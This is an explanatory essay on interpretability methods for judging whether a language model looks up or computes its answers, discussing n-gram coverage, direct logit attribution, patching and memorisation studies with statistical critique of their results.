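# How to tell whether a language model computed an answer or looked it up

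## What looking up and computing mean inside a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Given "The capital of France is", almost any model continues with "Paris". Given "36 + 59 =", a good one continues with "95". Most people would say that the model looked up the first answer and computed the second, but the output doesn't show whether they are right. The same network produces both answers through the same kind of arithmetic on large arrays of numbers.

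The type of question does not determine whether a model looks up the answer or computes it. "36 + 59 = 95" may well occur in the training text, and a model could store it just as it stores the name of a city. In Read the Sequences' *Artificial Addition*, a parable about a world without any theory of arithmetic, pocket calculators work by holding a giant lookup table of sums. For any sum in the table, such a calculator would display the same digits as a real one. Scott, in *What a Transformer Retrieves and What It Computes*, a 2026 draft on small language models, claims that even the Paris example is not a clean lookup, and that requiring a one-word answer pushes it further towards computation.

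### Tables and procedures

A lookup table stores one entry per case and can answer only those cases. A procedure is a set of steps shared across cases, so it can also answer cases that nobody stored. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, which cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. Someone who knows long multiplication can work out that the answer is 156 without having seen the problem before.

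Right answers alone therefore prove little about whether a model computed them when there are few possible cases. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a table of all their sums would take up a negligible part of even a small model. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for any model to store. *Representation in large language models* recounts a similar point that Bender and Koller made about conversation in 2020, that a system replying coherently to ever-changing inputs from a table alone would need infinitely many entries. Philosophers call an imaginary machine with such a table Blockhead, after Ned Block, who described it in 1981. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a sceptical view that real language models approximate Blockhead, using word-sequence statistics in place of a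 full table. They reject this as a description of whole models. In their account, a single model contains many mechanisms, only some of which resemble a table, and the sensible question is which of them handles a given task.

A heuristic counts as a procedure under the definition above, because it covers cases nobody stored, even if it gets some of them wrong. A model can therefore compute an answer without using the textbook method. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) draws a different distinction, between learning the rule and learning a heuristic that happens to suit the test. It argues that popular mathematics benchmarks cannot show which of these a model learned, because they score only the final answer to a multi-step problem. It instead tests the addition of two integers, where there is a single known algorithm to learn. Procedures can also contain tables. For example,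 a child who adds 36 and 59 in columns recalls that 6 + 9 is 15 and carries the 1. How language models add numbers bears on whether looking up and computing are opposites at all.

### What a model can retrieve, and from where

A model can retrieve an answer from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. It can also retrieve one from the prompt. If a user pastes in an encyclopedia article on France, for example, the model can copy "Paris" from it. Or it can call a search tool, a separate program that fetches text and adds it to the prompt. An investigator can check these last two sources by reading the prompt and the tool's log. Retrieval from the weights is the main subject here because it is harder to check. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights, with no index and no record of which ones mattered for a given answer.

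The weights can also store different kinds of information. A model may have stored a passage word for word, and *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, discusses the risk that it will then reproduce copyrighted or private text. It may have stored a fact, so that it gives the capital of France under many wordings, including some that weren't in its training text. Or it may have stored the answer to a particular question. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out a sceptical argument that training on billions of sentences leaves a model with ready answers to many questions and little need to reason. *Language Model Behavior* notes that a model may score too well on a benchmark whose questions ended up in its training data, since it may have stored the answers.

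Changing the prompt roughly separates these possibilities. Rewording the opening of a passage can be enough to stop a model from reciting it word for word, while a stored fact should still be retrievable after rewording. A stored answer to "36 + 59" does not help with "36 + 58". But the boundary between looking up and computing is not sharp. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, loosely defines memorisation as learning that involves only a little generalisation. On its scale, repeating a fact seen in training takes no generalisation, imitating a person's writing style takes some, and writing an original story takes a lot. It also says that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorising and generalising. Even retrieving a fact under a new wording takes some processing that is shared across wordings, because the model has to map the new wording to the same fact. An answer is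 looked up from the weights if the answer itself was stored there, even if retrieving it takes some processing.

### How a prediction adds up

Modern language models are transformers, neural networks that process the pieces of a text in parallel and relate them to one another through a mechanism called attention (Millière 2025, *Transformers*). These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model predicts one token at a time, so producing "95" takes one prediction if the model treats it as a single token and two if it splits every number into digits.

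At each token position the network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Scott and others build on the description of this vector in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector begins as an embedding, a fixed vector that the model holds for that token. Each layer then adds to it, first through attention heads and then through an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions. In the France prompt, a head could carry information from the position of "France" to that of "is", where the model has to produce the answer. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through thousands of simple units, called neurons, and adds their combined output to the vector.

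The residual stream is the running sum of all these outputs at one token position. It is an internal vector, whereas the context window is the text that the model can attend to. The two are easy to confuse, and *Projective Incidence Calculus* (2026), the companion guide to Scott's draft, explains the difference. A component is any part of the network that adds its own vector to the sum. Investigators choose how finely to divide the network into components. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses attention heads and single MLP neurons as its basic units, while other work treats a whole MLP block as one component.

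A transformer with no layers is a lookup table with one row per token. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can only predict the next token from the current one, and that the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token in the training text. The row for "Barack", for example, favours "Obama". Full-sized transformers keep this direct path from input token to output, and their attention heads and MLP blocks add to it.

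After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into scores. Each candidate token gets one score, its logit, and the token with the highest logit is the prediction. The formula, in the notation that Scott uses, is

L_v = Σ_j ⟨d_j, U_v⟩

Here v is a candidate token such as "Paris", and L_v is its logit. Σ_j adds up the terms for all the components j, including the starting embedding. The vector d_j is what component j adds to the residual stream, and U_v is the model's output vector for token v, which is one row of the unembedding matrix. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

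The formula works because the residual stream is a sum, and the inner product of a sum with U_v equals the sum of the separate inner products. Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit into these inner products, one for each component, with no approximation beyond rounding. When Scott split the winning logit of a small Qwen model into 49 parts (the embedding, plus one attention part and one MLP part for each layer), the parts added up to the logit with an average error below 0.00001. The formula gets more complicated when a model adds a constant to each token's logit, as some do, or rescales the residual stream before using it, as most do. This rescaling is called layer normalisation. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) treat it as multiplication by a single factor, but they note that the factor varies slightly from prompt to prompt, so comparing a component's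 contributions across prompts is slightly less exact than comparing contributions within one prompt.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

When a logit is a sum of contributions from several components, a token can have the highest logit even if no single component scores it highest. *Projective Incidence Calculus* gives a minimal example with two components and three candidate tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
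|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 adds | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Component 2 adds | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Component 1 alone would give B and component 2 alone would give C, but together they give A. Scott calls an answer emergent when the sum of the components ranks it first but no single component does. Something similar can happen with ordinary facts. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", Chughtai and colleagues describe some heads that raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy", and others that raise the scores of country names, such as "Spain" and "Italy", so "Italy" gains from both.

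In most writing about AI, "emergent" describes an ability that appears suddenly as models grow larger. The two senses are independent, since even a tiny model can produce an answer that is emergent in the sum, and an ability that appears abruptly with scale can produce answers that are each plain to read in one component. Scott's draft uses both senses. It also uses "scale-emergent" for the tendency of several components to favour the winning token separately, which was nearly absent in models of 70 and 160 million parameters and established at 410 million. Below, "emergent" always refers to the sum.

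### Intervening on a component

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to a token's logit, so it can miss a component that matters because a later one depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Direct logit attribution would assign the effect to the neuron and almost none of it to the head, although the circuit fails without the head.

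Ablation tests whether the answer depends on a component, such as an attention head. Researchers remove the component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. A changed answer doesn't show which information mattered. The internal state for "The Colosseum is in" carries the information that the text is English, that it asks for a location, and which landmark it concerns, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablation can disrupt the answer by removing any of these. Zeroing can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce, so the resulting behaviour may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. The guidance in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, takes this into account.

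Patching is more selective. The investigator replaces an internal state with one taken from another input and sees whether the answer follows. In the example that Heimersheim and Nanda use, the investigator

- runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of, say, one MLP block;
- runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the same block's output with the saved one;
- compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with their values in the unpatched run.

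The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" points to a state that carries information about the landmark.

The result depends on the direction of the copying. Copying a state from a run with the wrong answer into a run with the right one tests whether the original state was necessary, while copying in the other direction tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the other input, the test of necessity identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. The test of sufficiency identifies only the neuron, because correcting the head's output does not restore the answer while the embedding of "Peace" is still wrong. The test of necessity can miss an important component that has a backup, because disrupting one of two components that can each produce the answer leaves the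 answer intact. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 experiment in which other components compensated for about 70 per cent of what an ablation had removed.

### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers have proposed five kinds of evidence for telling lookup from computation. The first uses a lookup table, the store, built from known text (the reference corpus) or from the model's own outputs. An answer counts towards lookup if the store supplies it, and Scott uses this test to sort predictions into retrieved, selected and composed. The second is whether a single component, taken alone, already ranks the final answer first. If one does, that counts towards lookup, while an emergent answer, which appears only when components combine, counts towards computation. Third, a wide margin between the logits of the winning token and the runner-up counts towards lookup. Fourth, on a two-hop question, whose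 answer needs two facts joined by an unstated middle term, signs that the model uses the middle term to reach the answer count towards computation. Fifth, success on cases that the model cannot have stored counts towards a procedure.

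## Whether a table of known text contains the answer

Suppose a table of how often tokens follow one another in a large body of text gives the same next token as a language model. On the coverage view, the model's prediction then needs no further explanation, because the table gives the same answer without layers, attention heads or a transformer's arithmetic on arrays of numbers. This view doesn't require the model to contain a copy of the table. Under it, anyone who thinks the model worked something out has to find a prediction that the table can't match.

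A model could plausibly learn to predict as such a table would. When a context occurs often in the training text, the model reduces its training error by matching how often each token followed that context. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, sampled about 6,000 runs of seven tokens from a model's training text. The model's predictions were closer to the recorded frequencies for more common runs, although the fit varied widely for all but the most common ones. The test is also easy to run, because anyone who has the text can build the table without examining the model's internals. It gives a separate result for each token.

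### Matching a transformer with n-gram rules

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. A 4-gram table records how often each token followed each run of three tokens in a text. Engineers used such tables to predict text long before transformers existed. Most long runs in a new text do not appear in the table. The usual remedy, called backoff, is to drop the earliest token of the run, then the next earliest, until the table has a match.

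Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested how well more flexible tables could describe a transformer. Each of his rules takes up to seven of the preceding tokens and either keeps each one, drops it or lets any token stand in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". With seven tokens there are 378 distinct rules.

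He trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and took the counts from the same stories. He then tested about 22,000 tokens from 100 stories that the model had not trained on. For each token, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether both gave the same next token the highest probability. They agreed 78.0 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent with a different measure of closeness. With a larger model on Wikipedia, they agreed 68 per cent of the time.

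The TinyStories model predicted the story's actual next token 69.6 per cent of the time, so the closest rule agreed with the model more often than the story did. The rule also matched some of the model's mistakes. In one story, the word after "Roxy loved to" was "climb", but both the model and its closest rule predicted "play".

These agreement rates favour the rules, because Nguyen chose each one after seeing the model's prediction. A single backoff rule using the same seven tokens, which needs no such choice, agreed with the model only 56.7 per cent of the time. Letting the investigator choose how many of the latest tokens to use raised this to 65.6 per cent, allowing dropped tokens raised it to 71.1, and allowing wildcards as well raised it to 78.0. Some of this gain may come from better rules and some from having more chances to match. Nguyen calls his rules descriptive rather than explanatory,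 because nobody can use them to predict which rule will fit the model on the next token. He also thinks the best models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules, such as when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

### Three routes to a token

Scott takes the same idea further by sorting each prediction according to how well a store accounts for it. His store has three parts:

- n-gram tables for runs of one to four tokens;
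- a copying rule, which finds an earlier place in the prompt where the latest tokens also occurred and proposes whatever came next there;
- an optional grammar skeleton, which covers closed-class words, the small fixed groups such as articles and prepositions.

If a prompt mentions "Captain Vellory" and later ends in "Captain", for example, the copying rule proposes "Vellory". Each rule has a first choice, and together the rules propose about 540 candidate tokens. Scott then compares these candidates with the token that the model ranks first. That token counts as retrieved if it is at least one rule's first choice, as selected if it is a candidate but no rule's first choice, and as composed if it is not a candidate. Suppose the prompt is "She put the book on the", and the store's rules have "table" and "floor" as first choices and "shelf" as another candidate. Then "table" would count as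 retrieved, "shelf" as selected, and "harpsichord", if no rule proposes it, as composed.

He applied this to two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and to four sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. The results below are percentages of next-token predictions.

| Model | Source of the store | Retrieved | Selected | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
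| Qwen2.5-0.5B, two versions | the model's own outputs | about 25 | about 60 | about 15 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | a corpus | 26.4 | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Pythia 70M | a corpus | 35.6 | 56.6 | 7.8 |
| Pythia 160M | a corpus | 35.8 | 54.2 | 10.0 |
| Pythia 410M | a corpus | 36.8 | 51.6 | 11.6 |
| Pythia 1B | a corpus | 35.6 | 49.6 | 14.8 |

Scott concludes that these models mostly retrieve, and that a small core of real computation grows with model size. The first conclusion depends on counting selected tokens as retrieval. On ordinary text, the store covered about 85 per cent of the Qwen models' answers but ranked the answer first only about 25 per cent of the time. Scott also writes that the store reproduces roughly half of a model's predictions without linear algebra, but he does not reconcile this figure with the retrieved shares in the table, which are all well below it.

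One result suggests that the split between retrieved and composed tokens reflects a difference within the model itself. Scott stored parts of each Qwen model's weights at much lower precision, one block at a time, and recorded how often the prediction changed. In one model, retrieved tokens changed 3.6 per cent of the time and composed tokens 5.9 per cent. In the other, the figures were 2.4 and 18.8 per cent. But his instructions for repeating this test use only 80 contexts, of which about 12 would be composed, and the results differ a lot between the two models. Retrieved tokens also have a larger lead over the next most likely token, which may be enough to explain why they change less often.

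### How much weight the figures can bear

The draft has not been peer-reviewed, and Scott is an independent researcher. He reports that Anthropic's model Claude designed, wrote and ran the measuring programs, and that he checked the results himself. The code, test texts and stores are public, so others could repeat the work. A later code repository, *pic*, labels each claim of the wider theory as proved, empirical or open. Its proofs concern the theory's algebra and geometry, so the three-way split rests only on the measurements.

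Those measurements cover about 300 to 500 contexts per model, each at most 64 tokens long. A share p measured on n independent contexts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a composed share of 15 per cent in 500 contexts, this is √(0.15 × 0.85/500), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 12 to 18 per cent. With 300 contexts, the interval widens to about 4 points either way. Contexts from the same text tend to resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

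The Pythia percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 contexts per model. If each model was tested on 500 contexts, the rise from 7.8 per cent for the smallest model to 14.8 per cent for the largest is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The steps between neighbouring sizes are only 1.6 to 3.2 points, each with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 points either way, so the published shares are too imprecise to establish a rise at every step. A comparison on identical contexts might be more precise.

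More contexts would narrow these intervals. They would not help with the question of what a match between table and model means.

### Agreement does not show use

A calculator that looks up its sums displays the same digits as one that adds, as in the parable *Artificial Addition*. Two systems can agree because one uses the other, because both are right, or because both learned the same regularities. The last reason is common in language. For example, an n-gram table and any competent predictor of English will both often follow "as well" with "as", whatever method the predictor uses.

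A single match can also hide what the answer depended on. Consider the prompts "In France, people drive on the" and "In Japan, people drive on the". Both end in "drive on the", so a table that uses only the last three tokens has the same first choice for both. Suppose that choice is "right". A model that answers "right" for France and "left" for Japan is clearly using the country, but its answer for France still counts as retrieved because it matches the table's. To find out whether the model relies only on the recent tokens, an investigator would have to change the earlier ones and see whether the answer changes.

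Scott's software checks that his version of the store gives the same output as a reference version of the same rules, and that his version of the network gives the same predictions as the original. Neither check tests whether the network does anything like a lookup in the store. If anything, his other measurements count against a separate lookup mechanism, because the winning logit is spread over about as many components for retrieved tokens as for composed ones.

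The store's copying rule is also a procedure rather than a lookup table, since it works even on a name newly invented in the prompt. A token that counts as retrieved may therefore come from an n-gram table or from copying, and the published split does not separate the two. Only a token from the n-gram table would be evidence that the answer was stored in the weights.

For a single prediction, it is reasonable to prefer a simple explanation that fits over a complicated one, so a defender of the coverage view can argue that nobody should assume hidden reasoning behind "as well as". This argument is weaker for a whole model, because the simple explanation then has to cover every prediction, including the one about Japan. It also has to include whatever decides which rule applies, which Nguyen's rules leave out.

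### Passages that a model can guess

A model could match a table on one token for many reasons, and even a long match may not show that it recalled the text. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) argues that when a model reproduces 32 tokens in a row from its training text, it often has not recalled them.

Dentan and colleagues took passages of 64 tokens from the Pile, the public text on which the Pythia models trained, and studied models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. A passage is extractable if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32, which is a widely used test of word-for-word memorisation. One extractable passage they show is a list of drawing commands in which the numbers go up by one on each line. It occurs only twice in the training text, and a reader who had never seen it could continue it. Another comes from a news article about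 the Germanwings pilot and occurs 783 times. Its first half does not determine the exact wording of the second, so a model that gets every word right has very probably stored the wording.

Dentan and colleagues divide extractable passages into guessed and recalled. They count a passage as guessed if it follows a repeating or incrementing template, or if its two halves overlap enough on ROUGE, a standard measure of shared word sequences. They set the threshold at 0.5, which they interpret as the first half constraining half of the tokens in the second. They count every other extractable passage as recalled. They conclude that a significant proportion of extractable passages are guessed.

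To see whether the two classes correspond to a difference inside the model, they trained small convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, to sort passages into guessed, recalled and not memorised. The networks used the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 89.0 out of 100 on the class they handled worst. It was 64.7 for Prashanth and colleagues' four-way scheme from 2024, which separated passages partly by whether they occurred more than five times. In the largest model, the lower layers contributed most to identifying guessed passages and the final layers to identifying recalled ones.

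The score makes this evidence look more direct than it is. Repetitive text produces a visible diagonal pattern in the attention weights, and passages are classed as guesses largely because they are repetitive. The small networks may therefore have learned to recognise repetition, which would be there whether the model had guessed the passage or stored it. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their way of locating memorisation is indirect and suggest ablations as a next step. Another useful check would be writing new passages from the same templates. If the model completes those just as reliably, it does not need to have stored the originals to complete them. Even without the attention evidence, the drawing commands are a problem for the coverage view, because the corpus contains the right continuation and yet the model could have produced it without having stored it.

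A model may also retain little of some text in its training corpus. Dentan and colleagues cite evidence that a random string must occur at least a few dozen times in the training text before a model memorises it, but an n-gram table built from that text can have an entry for a sequence that occurred only once. If the model's answer matches that entry, general knowledge of the language may be a likelier explanation than memory of the one occurrence.

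### What 540 candidates contain by chance

Most of the coverage in Scott's results comes from selected tokens, so it matters how easily a set of 540 tokens can contain the model's answer. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. A set of 540 drawn at random, with every token equally likely, would contain any given answer about 0.36 per cent of the time, so 85 per cent is impressive by comparison.

But that comparison makes the store look better than it should, because language models mostly predict common tokens and the store's tables are full of them. The hundred most frequent words make up roughly half of ordinary English text. A fixed list of the 540 most frequent tokens would therefore contain a large share of the model's answers, even though it ignores the prompt. Scott does not report how large that share is, and without it we can't tell how much of the 85 per cent comes from matching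 the prompt to stored text.

A fairer baseline would use candidate sets that resemble the store's in everything except their connection with the prompt. For each prompt, the investigator could take the same number of candidates from those the store proposed for a different, randomly chosen prompt. These mismatched sets would have about the same mix of common and rare tokens. Suppose, hypothetically, that they contained the model's answer 60 per cent of the time. The candidates for the right prompt would then add 25 of the remaining 40 percentage points of coverage, so the store would account for 25/40, or about 63 per cent, of the answers that the mismatched sets missed. If the mismatched sets contained the answer 80 per cent of the time, the store would account for only a quarter of the answers they missed.

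Retrieved tokens also need a baseline. The table for runs of one token records only how common each token is, so its first choice is the same for every prompt. If Scott includes this table among the rules, the model's answer counts as retrieved whenever it is the most common token. Each additional rule creates another opportunity for a chance match. The investigator could also use the mismatched sets to measure this by recording how often one of their first choices was the model's answer.

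Even a good result against this baseline would leave most of the choice unexplained. If all tokens were equally likely, picking one out of 151,936 would take about 17 bits of information, or 17 successive halvings of the list. Narrowing the vocabulary to 540 candidates supplies about 8 bits, and choosing among those candidates takes the other 9. The real numbers are smaller because some tokens are far likelier than others, but the store may well supply less than half the information. Scott acknowledges that for selected tokens the choice happens outside the store. A model may work out at that step whether people drive on the left or the right, since an n-gram table could easily list both words after "drive on the". Counting selected tokens as retrieval assumes that this last step involves little or no computation, which is part of what the test was supposed to find out.

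### Stores made from the model's own outputs

For the main Qwen result, Scott built the table from the model's own outputs rather than from a corpus. This makes the test partly circular, because such a table tends to match the model however the model produced its answers. For example, a table recorded from a calculator would match the calculator's answers almost perfectly, so an investigator would conclude that it looks up its sums even though it computes them.

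The circularity is only partial, since Scott tested the store on separate contexts and its n-gram tables use only a few recent tokens. The store's success therefore shows that those tokens often narrow down what the model will predict. The model could be this predictable whether it stores answers or computes them. A store built from a corpus avoids the circularity. With that store, one Qwen model had a composed share of 12.8 per cent, close to the 15 per cent from the recorded store, so recording from the model does not seem to have inflated the coverage much. The other objections still apply to the corpus-based store.

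### What the composed tokens may be

Composed tokens are defined only as those the store failed to propose, so some may be mistakes or nearly arbitrary choices, although Scott describes composed tokens as genuinely computed. If the model continued "The capital of France is" with an unrelated word, the store would probably not propose that word, and the mistake would count as computation. The split records only whether the store matches the model, so it does not show how many composed tokens are errors. Scott describes a minority of composed tokens, 14 per cent in one Qwen model and 8 per cent in the other, as near coin-flips between forms such as "a" and "the", and not as novel computation.

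A composed token can also be something the model remembers. The n-gram tables use at most the last three tokens, so they cannot connect an answer to a name ten tokens earlier. If a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and then, after a long clause, asks for the city, the model may retrieve "Paris" from its weights while the last three tokens give the tables no basis for predicting it. A test based on the tables would then count a remembered fact as computed.

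Scott points out that a richer store would shrink the composed share, so he treats 15 per cent as an upper limit for this store. The limit applies to the share of tokens that a table of this kind leaves uncovered. The share the model computes could be higher, because the model may also have computed many of the tokens that count as retrieved or selected, or lower, because some composed tokens may be errors, near-ties or stored facts.

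The same doubt applies to Scott's explanation that Pythia 1B has a larger composed share than Pythia 70M because bigger models compute more. Nguyen found a similar drift away from short n-grams during the training of a single model. Late in training, its predictions moved away from rules that used four tokens or fewer but kept moving closer to rules that used six or seven. A model can therefore become harder to match with a table of short runs because it has become more like a table of longer ones.

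## Whether any single component already gives the answer

A store built from known text can match a model's answer whether the model computed it or looked it up, so another test is to look for the stored answer inside the network. If training stored the answer "Paris" in a particular attention head or neuron, that component's output alone should rank "Paris" first. If the model worked the answer out from several pieces of information, no single component should rank it first, and the answer should appear only in the sum of the components' outputs.

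The structure of an MLP block makes it plausible that a single component could give the answer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) treats each neuron as an entry in a table. The neuron's input weights are its key, which determines what text activates it. Its output weights are its value, the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. The paper compares each value with the model's output vectors to find which token it promotes. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, one neuron in layer 15 promoted "part". The next word was "part" in 92 per cent of the 50 passages that activated this neuron most, such as one ending in "owing in large". The neuron works much like a row in an n-gram table. If most remembered answers came from neurons like it, an investigator could find them by checking components one at a time.

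### Counting the components that rank the answer first

Scott turns this idea into a number, the readout multiplicity. For each prediction, he takes the 12 components that add most to the winning token's logit and counts how many of them would rank that token first on their own. In the notation used for direct logit attribution,

μ_t = the number of components j, among the 12 largest contributors to L_t, for which ⟨d_j, U_t⟩ > ⟨d_j, U_v⟩ for every other token v

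Here t is the winning token. In the earlier example from *Projective Incidence Calculus*, two components add (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3) to the logits of tokens A, B and C. A wins although neither component ranks it first, so its readout multiplicity is 0. If the second component added (3, 0, 2) instead, the logits would be (5, 3, 2). A would still win, but its readout multiplicity would be 1 because the second component would rank it first.

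Scott found that 84 per cent of composed tokens, those that his store of n-grams and copying rules did not propose, had a readout multiplicity of zero in the version of Qwen2.5-0.5B tuned for programming. The share was 76 per cent in the general version. Selected tokens, which the store proposed but did not rank first, averaged 1.45 and 1.06 in the same two models. The 84 and 76 per cent are upper limits on the share of composed tokens that are emergent, because a component outside the top 12 might rank the answer first. The model has 336 attention heads alone, so most of its components go unchecked.

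A component that ranks the network's answer first may still add too little to that answer's logit to determine the output by itself. Scott measures how widely the winning logit is spread across components using the participation ratio, (Σ_j c_j)² / Σ_j c_j², where c_j is what component j adds to that logit. If k components contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the ratio is k. In the Qwen models it was between 42 and 49, and Scott reports that individual components that ranked the answer first typically supplied less than a tenth of its logit.

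A multiplicity of zero does not rule out a lookup either. Suppose a model has stored the scores (4, 3, 3) for a particular prompt, but training has split them between two neurons, one adding (2, 3, 0) and the other (2, 0, 3). Both neurons respond only to that prompt. Together they are a lookup table with one entry, yet the answer, A, is emergent. Every transformer performs the same kind of addition on every token, so the addition that produces A can't distinguish computing from looking up.

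### Emergent answers that the store covers

Even by Scott's own standard, which uses the store to define retrieval, an emergent answer is weak evidence of computation. He compared covered and composed tokens with similar margins to check that the difference in multiplicity was not just a difference in the model's confidence. In the programming version, he reports 65 and 71 per cent for covered tokens and 17 and 16 per cent for composed ones, but does not state exactly what these are percentages of. They are probably the shares of tokens, in two ranges of margin, with at least one component that ranks the answer first, because if 84 per cent of composed tokens have no such component, 16 per cent have at least one.

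On that reading, about 68 per cent of covered tokens have a component that ranks the answer first, and 32 per cent do not. The store covers about 85 per cent of predictions and leaves 15 per cent composed. Out of 1,000 predictions, that would give:

| | At least one component ranks the answer first | No component does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the store | 578 | 272 | 850 |
| Composed | 24 | 126 | 150 |
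| Total | 602 | 398 | 1,000 |

Of the 398 emergent answers, the store covers 272, or 68 per cent. Using 65 or 71 per cent in place of 68 changes this share to 70 or 66 per cent. Composed tokens are emergent far more often than covered ones, but covered tokens are so much more numerous that they still supply most of the emergent answers. An emergent answer has about a 32 per cent chance of being composed, compared with 15 per cent for answers overall.

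The calculation is rough because the shares for tokens with similar margins may differ from the shares for all tokens. Covered tokens tend to have wider margins, and more of them may have a component that ranks the answer first. But the share of covered tokens with such a component would have to exceed about 85 per cent before most emergent answers were composed. Inferring lookup from a component that ranks the answer first is more reliable, since only about 4 per cent of such answers are composed, compared with 15 per cent of all predictions. However, the store's coverage is itself a doubtful sign of lookup.

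In the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, multiplicity was close to zero for every kind of token. If multiplicity were a test of lookup, these models would compute almost everything they produce, yet Scott's store covers 92 and 90 per cent of their predictions. The two measures also give opposite results for the effect of size. The composed share rises from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, which Scott interprets as bigger models computing more. But components that rank the answer first become common only between 160 and 410 million parameters, so if readability indicated lookup, the bigger models would compute less. The number of heads does not explain this change, since Pythia 1B has fewer heads (128) than Pythia 160M (144).

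Scott's draft uses both measures to define "composed". In its measurements, a token is composed if the store does not propose it. In its section on geometry, a token is composed if no component already ranks it first, and retrieved if one does. In the illustration above, the first definition makes 150 tokens composed and the second makes 398. The second also makes every composed token emergent by definition, so the finding that 84 per cent of composed tokens are emergent can't support it. Scott acknowledges that a readout multiplicity of zero is weaker than what he calls irreducibility, in which no smaller group of components would give the answer. An emergent answer might need only two components out of hundreds.

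### Stored facts that no single component supplies

The base rates show only that readability and coverage disagree, and either could be wrong. Evidence on plain factual recall is more direct, because a model can't work out which country the Colosseum is in without having stored something about it. If recall depends on many components, an answer that appears only in the sum of their outputs doesn't show that the model computed it.

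The neuron that promotes "part" is unusual. Geva and colleagues found the passage that activated each neuron most, then compared the token that came next with the token the neuron promotes most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and in the upper layers they matched for at most about 3.5 per cent of neurons. This is far above the chance rate of 0.0004 per cent, so some neurons store something like a next token, but most do not store it in a form this comparison can detect.

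They then looked at how neurons combine, using 4,000 sentence openings that the model had not trained on. A typical opening activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In every layer, for at least 68 per cent of openings, the top token in the layer's total output was not the top token of any of its neurons. So even the part of the network that most resembles a table usually produces a blend of its entries. The 68 per cent can't be compared with Scott's 84 because it concerns each layer's output, not the model's final answer.

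The exceptions partly support the readability view. When some neuron did agree with its layer, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60 per cent of cases, and the opening was shorter than five tokens in 43 per cent. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns. If so, readability would be a sign of one kind of lookup, the kind that n-gram tables also capture. However, common words are also the most likely to match by chance when a layer has thousands of neurons, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

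Chughtai and colleagues found that the answer is also spread across components when a model recalls a fact, such as which country the Colosseum is in. Using Pythia 2.8B, they split each attention head's contribution by the prompt words it came from, and found four mechanisms that add to the right answer. Subject heads raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum. Relation heads raise the scores of country names, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do some of each, and MLP blocks at the last position raise the scores of many countries without favouring the right one. Most of these mechanisms would do badly alone. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that adding up several shallow mechanisms is easier for a model than building a deep one that gets the answer exactly right.

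Some subject heads favour the right answer over the alternatives that were checked, so recall is not always emergent. But such a head may respond to the subject regardless of the question. One subject head raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt mentions Michael Jordan, even if the prompt asks which country he is from. If the prompt asked for his sport, an investigator would see the same output match the right answer.

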